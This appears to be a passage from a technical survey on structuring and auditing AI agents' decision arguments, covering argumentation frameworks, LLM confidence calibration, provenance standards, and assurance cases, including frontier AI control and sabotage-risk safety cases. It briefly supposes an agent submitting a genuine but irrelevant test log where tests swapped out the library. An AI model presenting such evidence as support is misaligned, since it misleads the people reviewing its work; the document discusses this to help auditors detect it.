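*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application that lets users apply the method. The app displays the graph with a slider for each base score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can upload PDF documents for the model to draw on. They can also type an objection into a chat, and the app can turn it into an argument. The app allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, but generates only two layers, to avoid overloading users. It handles one yes-or-no decision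 and one user at a time.

The app also offers a choice of three gradual semantics. With the refund objection attached to the premise, the library upgrade scores 0.53 under DF-QuAD and 0.61 under quadratic energy. A company with a release threshold of 0.6 would get opposite decisions from the same arguments, so it has to specify the semantics as well as the threshold in its policy.

### Correcting a score for every later case

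A correction in ArgLLM-App affects only the current decision, so if the agent undervalues missing refund tests today, it may do so again at the next upgrade. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, address this with ArgEval, a system whose corrections carry over to other cases. They call a method globally contestable if contesting its handling of one case can improve its results on others.

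ArgEval reads policy documents and builds one general QBAF for each option they discuss. Each argument has a formal condition, stored as a JSON schema, that specifies when it applies. For a new case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, the program deletes the arguments whose conditions fail, and DF-QuAD scores the remaining arguments. A company could write the refund objection once, with the condition that the library handles refunds and no test covers them, and it would apply to every upgrade that met the condition.

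The experiment concerned treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The system built graphs for nine treatments from four clinical guidelines. The researchers then generated 360 short patient descriptions by varying age, general fitness, tumour location and two other factors. They labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient, using rules that an oncologist had advised on and reviewed. This produced 3,240 labels. A score matched "recommended" if it was 0.5 or higher, "not recommended" if it was 0.5 or lower, and "maybe recommended" if it was between 0.25 and 0.75.

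The results depended heavily on the settings. With gpt-oss-20b, the share of matching labels ranged from 0.44 to 0.85 across eight variants, compared with 0.88 when the model was asked directly. With Qwen3-30B, the best variant reached 0.882, compared with 0.863 when the model was asked directly. Variants in which the model scored the treatment itself did badly, probably because a generally good treatment can still be wrong for a particular patient. ArgLLMs, where the model scores a claim about the specific case, showed the reverse pattern.

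To test contestation, the researchers chose a middling variant and looked at one patient for whom the system had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. They adjusted the scores of arguments about the radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract before the system could rule out surgery. Across all 3,240 labels, the match rate rose from 0.8009 to 0.8784, a gain of about 250 labels. The variant then matched about three more labels than gpt-oss-20b did when asked directly.

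This is a large effect for one correction, but it comes from a single case study with artificial patients, and the researchers did not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the clearer descriptions. They also chose the new scores to bring the radiotherapy just below 0.5, so the scores are settings that produce the right answer and should not be read as estimates. A careless edit to a shared graph would also be dangerous, because it would affect every upgrade that used the graph.

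### Whether the model's scores mean anything

A model's confidence is calibrated if, of the statements it scores at 0.8, about 80% turn out to be true. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence when the true chance was 9.6%.

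Supporting scores that are nine points too high can reverse a close verdict. If the agent's two supporting scores should have been 0.71 and 0.51 instead of 0.8 and 0.6, the case for version 2 falls from 0.53 to 0.49. If the scores of both objections were also nine points too high, the errors would largely cancel and the result would be 0.55. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when a model rates its own reasons more generously than the objections to them.

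Models differ widely in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses at random among four answers and reports 25% confidence can expect 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser would, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models in the test, scored 0.367. A record that stores "confidence: 0.8" without the model's name and version therefore omits most of what a reader needs to interpret the number.

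Small models can be even worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under simple prompts, whether or not they are right. Part of the problem may be how models report confidence rather than what they have learned. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but in an internal direction almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. Adjusting the model internally to match the two made its stated confidence much more accurate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training can also improve calibration, with gains across 16 benchmarks. An outside auditor usually can't apply either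 method to someone else's model.

The best evidence for model-supplied scores comes from a test of ArgLLMs. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared asking the model for a score with three more elaborate methods, which generate ten samples and measure how much they agree. Asking gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of 36 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method. The models were small, and each configuration ran once. The test also judged only the final verdict on the claim, so it shows that the scores carry useful information but not that each argument's score is accurate.

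The correct score for strength of support is hard even to define. An auditor can check whether the tests passed and count how often the maintainer was right, but can't observe that passing tests support safety to degree 0.8. A company could, however, keep the agent's final scores and compare them with what happened. If 200 upgrades scored about 0.8 and 130 of them caused no trouble, a score of 0.8 from that agent and that rule means about a 65% chance of a trouble-free upgrade.

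### What a Bayesian network would need

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles. Each node is a variable with a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. These numbers have a defined meaning, and probability theory determines how evidence about some variables changes the probabilities of the others, so nobody has to choose a semantics.

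Suppose the tests are the only evidence, half of such upgrades are safe, and safe versions always pass. The earlier finding that tests catch an average of 47% of artificial faults in directly used libraries suggests that roughly 53% of unsafe versions also pass. The probability that version 2 is safe, given that the tests passed, is then 1 / (1 + 0.53) = 0.65. Now suppose that half of all dangerous faults concern refunds, which the tests never exercise. The chance that an unsafe version passes rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.765, and the probability of safety falls to 0.57. The objection correctly leaves "all tests passed" certain and changes only the conditional probability that connects the tests to safety.

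The network can also avoid counting the maintainer's opinion three times by making the release notes, changelog and forum post all depend on one node for that opinion. DF-QuAD has no way to do this. Its formula for combining supporters has the same form as noisy-OR, a shortcut in Bayesian networks that gives the probability that at least one of several independent causes takes effect.

Bayesian networks can require many probabilities. A yes-or-no claim with ten yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, whereas a QBAF needs 11 base scores. Shortcuts such as noisy-OR reduce the total, but only by assuming independence again. Filling in the tables also requires knowing how often unsafe versions pass the tests and how often working software produces a complaint about refunds. Few companies have such figures, and engineers who try to assign a probability to a safety argument face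 the same lack of data. If a language model estimates the probabilities instead, they need the same calibration checks as base scores.

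## Evidence and where it came from

Whatever score a reviewer gives the claim "all tests passed", somebody has to be able to check the claim by opening the test log and finding out how the log was produced. An argument record needs to keep the claim, the log and the log's origin separate, because they are easy to merge.

- The premise is what the agent asserts, here the sentence "all tests passed".
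- The evidence is the object that the agent offers in support, here the test log.
- The provenance is the history of that object: which run produced the log, when, on which version of the library, and who was responsible.

For example, an argument might include the premise that all tests passed on version 2 of a program, and cite a test log as evidence. If the log lists a failure, the premise is false. If the log comes from a run on version 1, it may be accurate, but a reader can find the mistake only by checking its provenance. Even a log from the right version may not justify the word "all" if it ends "412 passed, 9 skipped".

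AIF does not require a writer to make these distinctions. An I-node can hold a sentence or a piece of data, and its origin goes in optional attributes such as creator and date. Other standards handle origin much better, although some cannot record support.

### The test log in PROV

The general standard for provenance on the web is PROV, whose data model W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines. It has three basic types.

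- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea.
- An activity occurs over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is much wider than "AI agent".

The table encodes the test log in PROV's own notation, with invented names.

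| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `entity(log)` | The test log exists |
| `activity(run, 2026-12-01T14:00:00, 2026-12-01T14:06:00)` | A test run took six minutes |
| `used(run, library_v2)` | The run used version 2 of the library |
| `used(run, test_suite)` | The run used the company's tests |
| `wasGeneratedBy(log, run)` | The run produced the log |
| `wasAssociatedWith(run, coding_agent)` | The coding agent had a responsible role in the run |
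| `actedOnBehalfOf(coding_agent, company)` | The company keeps some responsibility |
| `wasDerivedFrom(report, log)` | The agent's report draws on the log |

A program can follow these statements from the report to the log, then to the run, and then to version 2. If the agent had tested version 1 by mistake, the program would detect the error without reading the agent's prose.

A valid PROV record can be nearly empty. The standard lets a writer state when a log was created and omit the activity that produced it. A company that wants auditable logs has to require any details the standard leaves optional.

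PROV has no relation for saying that evidence supports a claim. The nearest is derivation, and W3C warns that using one thing while making another is not enough to establish a derivation. A painter may mix paint that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that paint. The writer of a PROV record must decide when a derivation holds. Derivation also doesn't imply support, since the agent's report would derive from the log even if the agent had misread it.

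PROV lets a writer record where provenance statements themselves came from. A named set of statements, called a bundle, is an entity with an author and a date. An auditor could then find out whether the statements in the table came from the server that ran the tests or from the agent under review.

### Nanopublications and micropublications

Scientists have a similar problem with journal articles, which bundle many findings together and make it hard to cite or check just one. *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (2010) presented a model for publishing core statements with their context as RDF. A nanopublication has three parts, according to the documentation of nanopub, a Python library for creating nanopublications. The entries for the upgrade might be as follows.

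- Assertion: version 2 passed every test in the company's suite.
- Provenance: the assertion derives from this log, which came from this run.
- Publication information: who created the nanopublication, when, and under what licence.

The separation between the second and third parts would suit AI work, where a test server may produce the log and a language model may write the nanopublication. But naming an assertion's source does not establish that the source supports it. An earlier version of the format had a part named "Support", but it held descriptive terms, such as species and cell type, for filtering large collections. A writer could publish "this log supports that claim" as its own nanopublication, but would have to take the word "supports" from another vocabulary.

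*Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) presents one such vocabulary. It was partly motivated by an earlier study of more than 300 publications on a single neuromuscular disorder, which found reviews that presented statements as facts even though the chain of citations behind them led to no evidence. Citing whole articles makes this hard to notice. A micropublication can instead cite a particular statement in another work and link it to the underlying data and the method that produced them.

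Clark and colleagues define the micropublication of an argument *a* as MPₐ = ⟨Aₘₚ, c, A_c, Φ, R⟩.

- Aₘₚ identifies who turned the argument into a micropublication.
- c is the main claim, and A_c identifies who made it.
- Φ is the set of elements, which may include statements, data, methods and attributions.
- R is the set of "supports" and "challenges" relations between elements of Φ.

The "supports" relations cannot form a circle, and they all eventually lead to the claim, c. In the library upgrade, the test suite is a method that supports the log, and the log supports "all tests passed", which supports "version 2 is safe". The failed refund challenges the claim.

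The objection that the tests never cover refunds fits less well because, as in a QBAF, it cannot target the inference step. The best target is probably the test suite, but targeting the suite would also challenge claims about ordinary payments, which it may test thoroughly.

Clark and colleagues also make support transitive, so that if x supports y and y supports z, x supports z. Transitivity fails for fallible reasoning. Suppose a faulty configuration produces a log that reads "0 tests run, 0 failed". The log supports "no test failed", which is ordinarily a reason to think a version is safe, but this log is no reason to think the version is safe.

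### Evidence lines in genetics

Geneticists often have to judge whether a gene variant causes a disease, and they have standards for recording that judgement as data. The *SEPIO Modeling Framework*, from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), describes the Scientific Evidence and Provenance Information Ontology (SEPIO). SEPIO began as an ontology for data linking genes to traits, and its core can now be used for any subject. GA4GH built its variant annotation specification on SEPIO.

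The specification separates a possible fact, or proposition, from a statement that asserts it. GA4GH's *Design Decisions* explains that several statements and pieces of evidence can then share one proposition, so a program can collect everything for or against it. An evidence line links one or more pieces of information to a proposition and records what somebody judged them to show. In the specification's example, figures on how common a variant of the BRCA2 gene is in the population give moderate support to the proposition that the variant causes breast cancer.

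The test log could also have an evidence line. The field names below come from GA4GH's *Evidence Line*, which still labels the class as in trial use.

| Field | Required? | Entry for the test log |
|---|---|---|
| `targetProposition` | No | Version 2 is safe to deploy |
| `hasEvidenceItems` | No | The test log |
| `directionOfEvidenceProvided` | Yes | Supports (the alternatives are "disputes" and "neutral") |
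| `strengthOfEvidenceProvided` | No | Weak |
| `specifiedBy` | No | The company's guideline for judging test results |
| `contributions` | No | The reviewer who made the judgement, and when |

These fields record "weak support" as a named person's conclusion, reached by a stated method that a second reviewer can repeat. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft for one set of genetic guidelines, also combines evidence lines into a total score and uses fixed thresholds to turn that total into a category, so an auditor can recompute the result.

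In the SEPIO Framework's *Evidence Line*, information becomes evidence only when somebody assesses it against a proposition, so the test log is not evidence until somebody does so. The quality of the information has its own field because it does not depend on what anyone uses the information to show. A high-quality log can still give weak support to a claim about refunds.

Curators divide the same evidence in different ways. CIViC, a database of genetic variants in cancer, treats one published study as a single evidence line, but under the ACMG guidelines, which many laboratories follow, the same study counts as two. A program that counted evidence lines would give the study twice as much weight under the guidelines.

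Curators also use different categories. CIViC's *Direction* applies "does not support" both to studies that found no response to a drug and to studies that were inconclusive. GA4GH has separate values for "disputes" and "neutral", so anyone converting a "does not support" record has to go back to the study to choose between them.

A standard can exist without the data containing these judgements. ClinGen's *Evidence Lines* covers records from ClinVar, a public archive of interpretations of genetic variants. Classifications of inherited variants there have no evidence lines, and those of somatic (acquired) variants have them only for the two highest tiers of clinical impact.

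### What each format leaves out

| Format | Origin of the log | Support for the claim | Reason the log is relevant | Objection to the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | Yes, in detail | No | No | No |
| AIF | Optional attributes | Yes, as an RA-node | Yes, as a scheme or further premise | Yes |
| Nanopublication | Yes | Only with another vocabulary | Only with another vocabulary | Only with another vocabulary |
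| Micropublication | Attribution and method | Yes | As a supporting statement | No |
| GA4GH evidence line | Yes | Yes, with direction and strength | In the method or a free-text description | No dedicated field |

No single format covers everything, but the formats can share identifiers. The file that holds "all tests passed" as an AIF premise can point to a PROV entity for the log. RA1, the inference from the test results, can also be a PROV entity, with a record of who drew it. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* pairs an argument graph with a PROV record in this way.

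### Extending PROV to AI agents

PROV's general types can describe an AI agent, but none is specific to prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds subtypes for both. A model call is an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. A tool call is another activity, which one or more model calls may inform. The software records most of this automatically as the agent works.

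Researchers tried the provenance graph at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a system that controls a metal 3D printer. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings, a routine scores them, and an agent built on GPT-4o chooses one. Each choice affects the next layer, so an early mistake can spread through thousands of layers. The graph lets an engineer trace a bad layer back to the prompt and response that led to it. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development.

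For the library upgrade, such a record could show that someone had prompted the agent to run only the fastest tests. It would omit other things an auditor may want. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general provenance models do not specify how to represent corrections, rejected alternatives or human validation in a conversation with a model.

A record of an agent's work also mixes observation with interpretation. In LEDGER, Kim and colleagues keep the two in separate layers. They first copy the session transcript unchanged, and a fixed program divides it into records and marks any rows it does not recognise. A language model then interprets the records and draws a graph. If the graph looks wrong, a reviewer can check whether the mistake came from the working agent or from the model that drew the graph.

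Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn this separation into a general scheme in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They reviewed 71 works and defined nine relations, grouped into four families by how someone would establish them.

| Relations | How to establish them | Example from the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Use, generate, update | Usually by reading what the software logged | The agent opened the test log |
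| Derive | By comparing the contents of two items | "All tests passed" restates the log's last line |
| Depend on, trigger | Usually by removing or changing an item and running the agent again | With a different log, the agent would have decided differently |
| Support, contradict, invalidate | By judging the contents | The log is a good reason to think version 2 safe |

PROV has no equivalent of support or contradiction. Wang and colleagues also label each relation by its origin: instrumented if the software logged it, inferred if a person or model judged it afterwards, and declared if the agent reported it about itself. Support can only be inferred or declared, however detailed the logging. Wang and colleagues advise companies that want auditable agents to log each step, then spend the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun the agent and on a written procedure for judging support.

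Their definition of support omits the warrant, the information that connects one item to another. They hold that one item supports another if accepting the first raises the case for the second above a threshold fixed in advance, and that a third party can decide this by reading only the two items. But a person who reads the test log and the sentence "version 2 is safe to deploy" also needs to know that the company handles refunds and what each test covers to judge whether the log is enough. Neither item contains this warrant, so the record has to store it as well.

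### How often cited sources support the claim

A citation is the simplest way for a model to declare a link to evidence. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures these links with two tables, each with a row for every statement in an answer and a column for every source. Table C has a 1 wherever the answer cites the source for the statement, and Table F has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement.

- Citation accuracy = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣC
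- Citation thoroughness = Σ(C ⊙ F) / ΣF

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching cells, so the numerator counts the accurate citations. In one example, an answer has seven citations, of which four are accurate, and its sources provide ten supporting links. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Neither measure counts sources that contradict a statement, so an agent could cite the test log and the maintainer's notes perfectly, score 100% on both measures, and never mention the failed refund.

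*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from two benchmarks of systems that search for sources and write reports. On 100 doctoral-level research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On 100 tasks drawn from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and grading differ, and newer models have since come out. Even at 94% accuracy, a report with 50 citations would contain about three that fail to support their claims, rising to eleven at 78%.

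The same paper distinguishes these failures from links to sources that do not exist. A fixed program can usually find a dead link, but somebody has to read a real source to check whether it supports the claim.

When several agents pass text to one another, any of them may introduce an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore tests each agent's output separately in three open-source research systems. It samples up to ten sentences per agent on each of 20 tasks, discards those that need no citation, and calculates each agent's mistake rate. This method depends on provenance, because the evaluator needs to know what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

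### An authentic log that is irrelevant

Suppose the agent submits a log in which every test passed, but the tests replaced version 2 of the payment library with a stand-in, so none of version 2's own code ran. The log can still have a flawless history. Its PROV record can be complete and link it to a run with version 2 installed. The file can also still match the cryptographic hash that the test server computed, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character.

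The hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the server computed it. PROV would correctly record where the log came from. A nanopublication of "all tests passed" would be valid and true, and both AIF and micropublications would allow a link from the test result to safety. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the run used version 2, because the server supplied it, but did not depend on it. The log does not support the agent's decision, even though the decision may depend on it.

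A reviewer can set an evidence line's direction to the standard value "neutral" when a log is irrelevant or inconclusive. That value does not distinguish between the two, so the reviewer also has to write down the reason. If the agent had filled in the field itself and entered "supports", the file would have been just as valid.

A reviewer can check the log's relevance by breaking the refund function in a copy of version 2 and running the tests again. If they all still pass, the original log would have looked the same whether or not refunds worked. In the earlier Bayesian example, unsafe versions would pass as often as safe ones, and the probability of safety would stay at its starting value of 0.5.

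The original log is still good evidence that the company's own code works with the stand-in, which is a narrower claim. Relevance is a property of the link between the log and a claim, so marking the file as "verified" cannot establish it. In AIF, the objection that a stand-in replaced the library would attack RA1. The log of the deliberately broken run would be evidence for that objection, with its own hash and provenance.

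## Assurance cases: arguments on which a decision rests

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated requirement such as safety. People rely on it to decide whether to approve the system for use. The record of the library upgrade would become an assurance case if the company used it to decide whether to deploy version 2.

Assurance cases are the most developed industrial use of structured argument, largely because regulators expect them. *Model based system assurance using the structured assurance case metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports that safety cases are a key part of regulation in the nuclear, defence, aviation and railway industries. Engineers used to write them as plain text, which readers could interpret differently, so many now draw them as diagrams.

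The most widely used kind of diagram is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). It starts with the main claim, called a goal, and uses strategies to break it into smaller goals until each can cite a piece of evidence, called a solution. For the upgrade, the strategy might be to argue for each payment function in turn. The goal for ordinary payments would cite the test log. The goal for refunds would have nothing beneath it and would be marked "undeveloped". The diagram would show this gap before anyone objected, but only because its author had divided the claim by function.

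Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a simpler notation with the three elements in its name. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets minimum requirements for the contents of an assurance case but does not prescribe a notation. Neither GSN nor CAE had a specific way to express a counter-argument when Wei and colleagues wrote, but a 2021 version of GSN added one.

### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

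Each GSN software tool defined its own file structure, the same problem AIF was meant to solve for debates. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets software standards, responded with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which can hold cases from either notation. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), the current formal standard is version 2.3, from October 2023. A beta of version 2.4 appeared in September 2026.

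A SACM file divides a case into three kinds of package.

- Argument packages hold the claims and the relationships between them.
- Artifact packages describe the evidence, along with the activities, people and techniques that produced it. They overlap with PROV.
- Terminology packages define the words that the claims use.

Few argument formats include terminology packages, but they would help here. The term "Version 2" could point to one exact release, and the expression "safe to deploy" could be tied to the company's release policy. Two reviewers could then tell whether they disagreed about the library or about the meaning of "safe".

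In an argument package, an `AssertedInference` leads from one or more claims to another claim, and an `AssertedEvidence` relationship leads from an artifact to a claim. Setting the field `isCounter` to true turns either relationship into an objection. OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* classes both claims and relationships as assertions, so one relationship can be the target of another. The objection about refunds can therefore point at the inference from the test results.

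| Part of the upgrade record | AIF | SACM 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2 is safe to deploy | I1 | Claim C1 |
| All tests passed | I2 | Claim C2 |
| The test log | Another I-node, or an attribute of I2 | An artifact, joined to C2 by `AssertedEvidence` |
| The step from the tests to safety | RA1 | An `AssertedInference` from C2 to C1 |
| The tests never exercise refunds | I4, with CA1 pointing at RA1 | Claim C4, with a counter-inference pointing at the inference from C2 to C1 |
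| The failed refund | I5, RA3 and I6, with CA2 and CA3 | Claims C5 and C6, an inference between them, and counter-inferences between C6 and C1 |
| A reviewer's preference for observed failures | A PA-node | No dedicated element |
| Whether a claim still needs support | No dedicated element | The claim's declared status |

SACM represents the argument about as well as AIF does, and it represents the evidence much better. Its main omission is the preference, which decided the case under Dung's semantics.

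Every assertion in SACM 2.3 has a declared status. The examples below are possible entries for the upgrade.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `asserted` | The default: the author puts the claim forward | All tests passed |
| `needsSupport` | The author has yet to provide further argument | Refunds work |
| `assumed` | The author takes it as true without support | The test server installed the right version |
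| `axiomatic` | It needs no argument | The company handles refunds |
| `defeated` | Counter-evidence or argument defeats it | The tests cover every payment function |
| `asCited` | The status comes from another claim that this one cites | The change is compatible, cited from the maintainer's own case |

These statuses would let a program list everything an agent had assumed, or every claim that still needed support. However, the author sets each status, and no program computes it. If an agent adds the failed refund as counter-evidence and leaves "version 2 is safe" as `asserted`, the reader has to notice the conflict.

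The status `asCited` is mainly for combining cases from different organisations. An author can put selected claims in a package interface, and another author can connect several interfaces through a package binding. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a European train control system, where one case covers the onboard equipment and another covers the trackside equipment. Each exposes only its top claim, and a third case uses both claims to support the claim that the whole system is safe. A library's maintainer could publish a case for compatibility in the same way. The company would not have to copy the maintainer's argument, but an auditor who could see only the interface would still have to trust that argument without checking it.

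### Exchanging a case between tools

OMG tests conformance by whether a tool can import and export the right files. Version 2.3 has five conformance points, for arguments, artifacts, terminology, complete assurance cases and a profile for UML (a common language for software diagrams). Only the one for complete assurance cases is mandatory. Passing it shows that a tool can read and write the format, but not whether the arguments are good.

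Errors can arise even when tools exchange files. SACM has an element called `ArgumentReasoning`, which explains an inference and is the closest the standard comes to a field for a warrant. In *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*, a report filed in February 2026, Wheeler found that the standard does not specify how a diagram should attach this element to an inference. A line between the two could mean that the explanation is a premise or only a note, so two tools could save the same diagram as different arguments. The machine-readable UML profile does not resolve the ambiguity, because it omits restrictions that the written standard imposes. The profile also misspells the property `target` as "targt" in one place.

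Another drawback of storing a warrant as `ArgumentReasoning` is that SACM does not class it as an assertion, so critics have no proper way to defeat it. As in AIF, writing the warrant as a premise is safer.

### What the 2.4 beta changes

The declared status in SACM 2.3 combines several kinds of information. If somebody defeats an assumption, its status has to change from `assumed` to `defeated`, and the file no longer shows that it was an assumption. OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, a draft annex, reduces the list of statuses to `asserted`, `assumed` and `axiomatic`. A file then records separately whether an item is defeated, needs development or cites something else. The annex also adds standard fields for an external document's address and the relevant part of the document, so a claim could cite one line of a test log.

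Version 2.4 also defines relationships more precisely. In the drafts, if the source is undefeated, the target of an ordinary inference is undefeated and the target of a counter-inference is defeated. In the upgrade example, if the maintainer's statement and the user's report both stand, along with the steps from them, these rules make "version 2 is safe" both undefeated and defeated. Somebody has to reject one of the steps or leave its status undetermined. Dung's semantics can represent this conflict as two acceptable positions.

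OMG's optional extension, *Advanced Arguments*, lets an author label an inference by type. "Sufficient" means that the source is enough to establish the target, "collective" means that all the sources are necessary and together sufficient, and "probable" means that the source only makes the target more probable. The inferences from the maintainer's statement and the failed refund would both fit "probable", which would remove the contradiction. The extension also lets authors give assertions numerical strengths and write rules for calculating one strength from another. It does not define what a strength means, so authors would still have to specify that in the file.

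The other optional extension that matters for auditing, in OMG's draft of the *SACM Argumentation Metamodel*, allows several assessors to judge the same case and disagree.

- An assessor can replace or delete parts of the case within their own assessment, so the author's version survives.
- A `Gap` records that something is missing, such as a test of refunds.
- A further field records whether an assessor declared an item defeated by opinion, by logic or by a stated rule.

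A `Gap`, which has no equivalent in AIF, is useful because a reviewer can record it before knowing whether the missing item would help or harm the case. But both extensions belong to separate conformance points in the informative part of the standard, so one tool may write an auditor's assessment that another conforming tool cannot read.

### Linking claims to formal proofs

An assurance case in SACM can also cite machine-checked proofs as evidence. *Integration of Formal Proof into Unified Assurance Cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2020) builds the format into Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. A claim in the document can contain a link to a theorem. Isabelle checks that the theorem exists and that the link has the right type, and repeats the checks whenever somebody edits the document.

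They tried it on Tokeneer, a system that controls the door to a secure area by checking a visitor's card and fingerprint. Their model has 60 state variables and 38 main operations. They proved three security properties that the original developers could argue for only semi-formally, and found that the original specification omitted several conditions the proofs needed. Those omissions would have been hard to spot by reading the prose, since the system had already passed an independent security evaluation.

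For the payment library, a claim that refunds never exceed the original payment could link to a proof. If an engineer changed the formal model so that the proof failed, Isabelle would report the error in the assurance case as well. People must still judge informally whether the model matches the real library, so Foster and colleagues conclude that assurance cases can never be fully formal.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

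Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, have begun to use safety cases too. In an inability case, they argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm. In a control case, they accept that it could and argue that safeguards would prevent it. In January 2025, researchers from the UK government's AI institute and Redwood Research published a sketch of a control case. In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low. Both documents are in prose, so an auditor who wanted an argument graph would have to extract one.

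A small research project has shown that assurance cases for AI can be machine-readable. *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) describes a GSN argument, stored in RDF and OWL, about a language model's resistance to adversarial prompts, which are written to make it misbehave. The same file held data on known attacks, such as how often each succeeded against a particular model. A program could therefore retrieve the current figures behind a claim, and engineers could update them after a new experiment. The researchers wrote the ontology by hand and had not yet tested it in a real deployment.

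*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail how confident anyone can be in such a case. It applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of an inability case about cyberattacks. The details of the case are hypothetical, and its top claim is that deploying an AI system would not pose unacceptable cyber risk.

Assurance 2.0 begins with logical soundness, which requires every step between claims to be deductively valid and the evidence for each claim at the bottom of the argument to pass a chosen threshold. In the example, one claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims give the time needed for monitoring, for revising the safety case and for the emergency shutdown. These do not entail the seven-day claim by themselves, because there might be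 delays between the stages. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that each stage follows the last without delay. This makes the step valid and gives critics a specific claim to dispute, as an engineer could who knows that nobody is on call at weekends.

Under the same discipline, the agent's argument about the library would need to add to "All tests passed" a side-claim that the tests cover everything that matters for safety. The objection about refunds would then contradict that side-claim directly, so it would attack a premise instead of undercutting a step.

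### From the leaves to the top claim

The claims at the bottom of the argument, called leaves, rest on evidence, and evidence rarely makes a claim certain. Assurance 2.0 therefore measures how much the evidence adds. Two of its measures compare the probability of claim C before and after learning evidence E:

- Keynes(C, E) = log(P(C|E) / P(C))
- Eells(C, E) = P(C|E) − P(C)

Both help avoid the common mistake of crediting the evidence for confidence people already had. In the earlier Bayesian example, the chance that version 2 was safe rose from 0.5 to 0.65 when the tests passed, so the Eells measure is 0.15. If half the dangerous faults concern refunds, the measure falls to 0.07. It is zero for the log of a run that replaced the library with a stand-in.

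There may be no data from which to estimate these probabilities for claims about future events. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts estimates a probability. Barrett and colleagues propose a version with language models as the experts, which they argue makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect. Reproducible estimates are useful to an auditor, but overconfident models could consistently produce the same wrong estimate.

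The next step is to carry the probabilities up to the top claim. If the top claim needs n components to be true, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Assurance 2.0 offers two calculations:

- Sum of doubts: 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]
- Product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the confidence levels of the components assumes that the components are independent. Adding up the doubts about each component and subtracting the total from 100% gives a lower limit on confidence in the claim that holds even if the components are related. Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to a fragment with seven components. To reach 95% confidence in its claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every component. With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the claim would be only 70% by multiplication and 65% by the sum of doubts. With 100 components, each would need about 99.95% for the claim to reach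 95%.

Few judgements about what attackers might do with a future model can justify a figure like 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues note that other structures might do better, such as several different arguments supporting the same claim. That helps only if the arguments do not share a weakness, as two statements by the same maintainer would.

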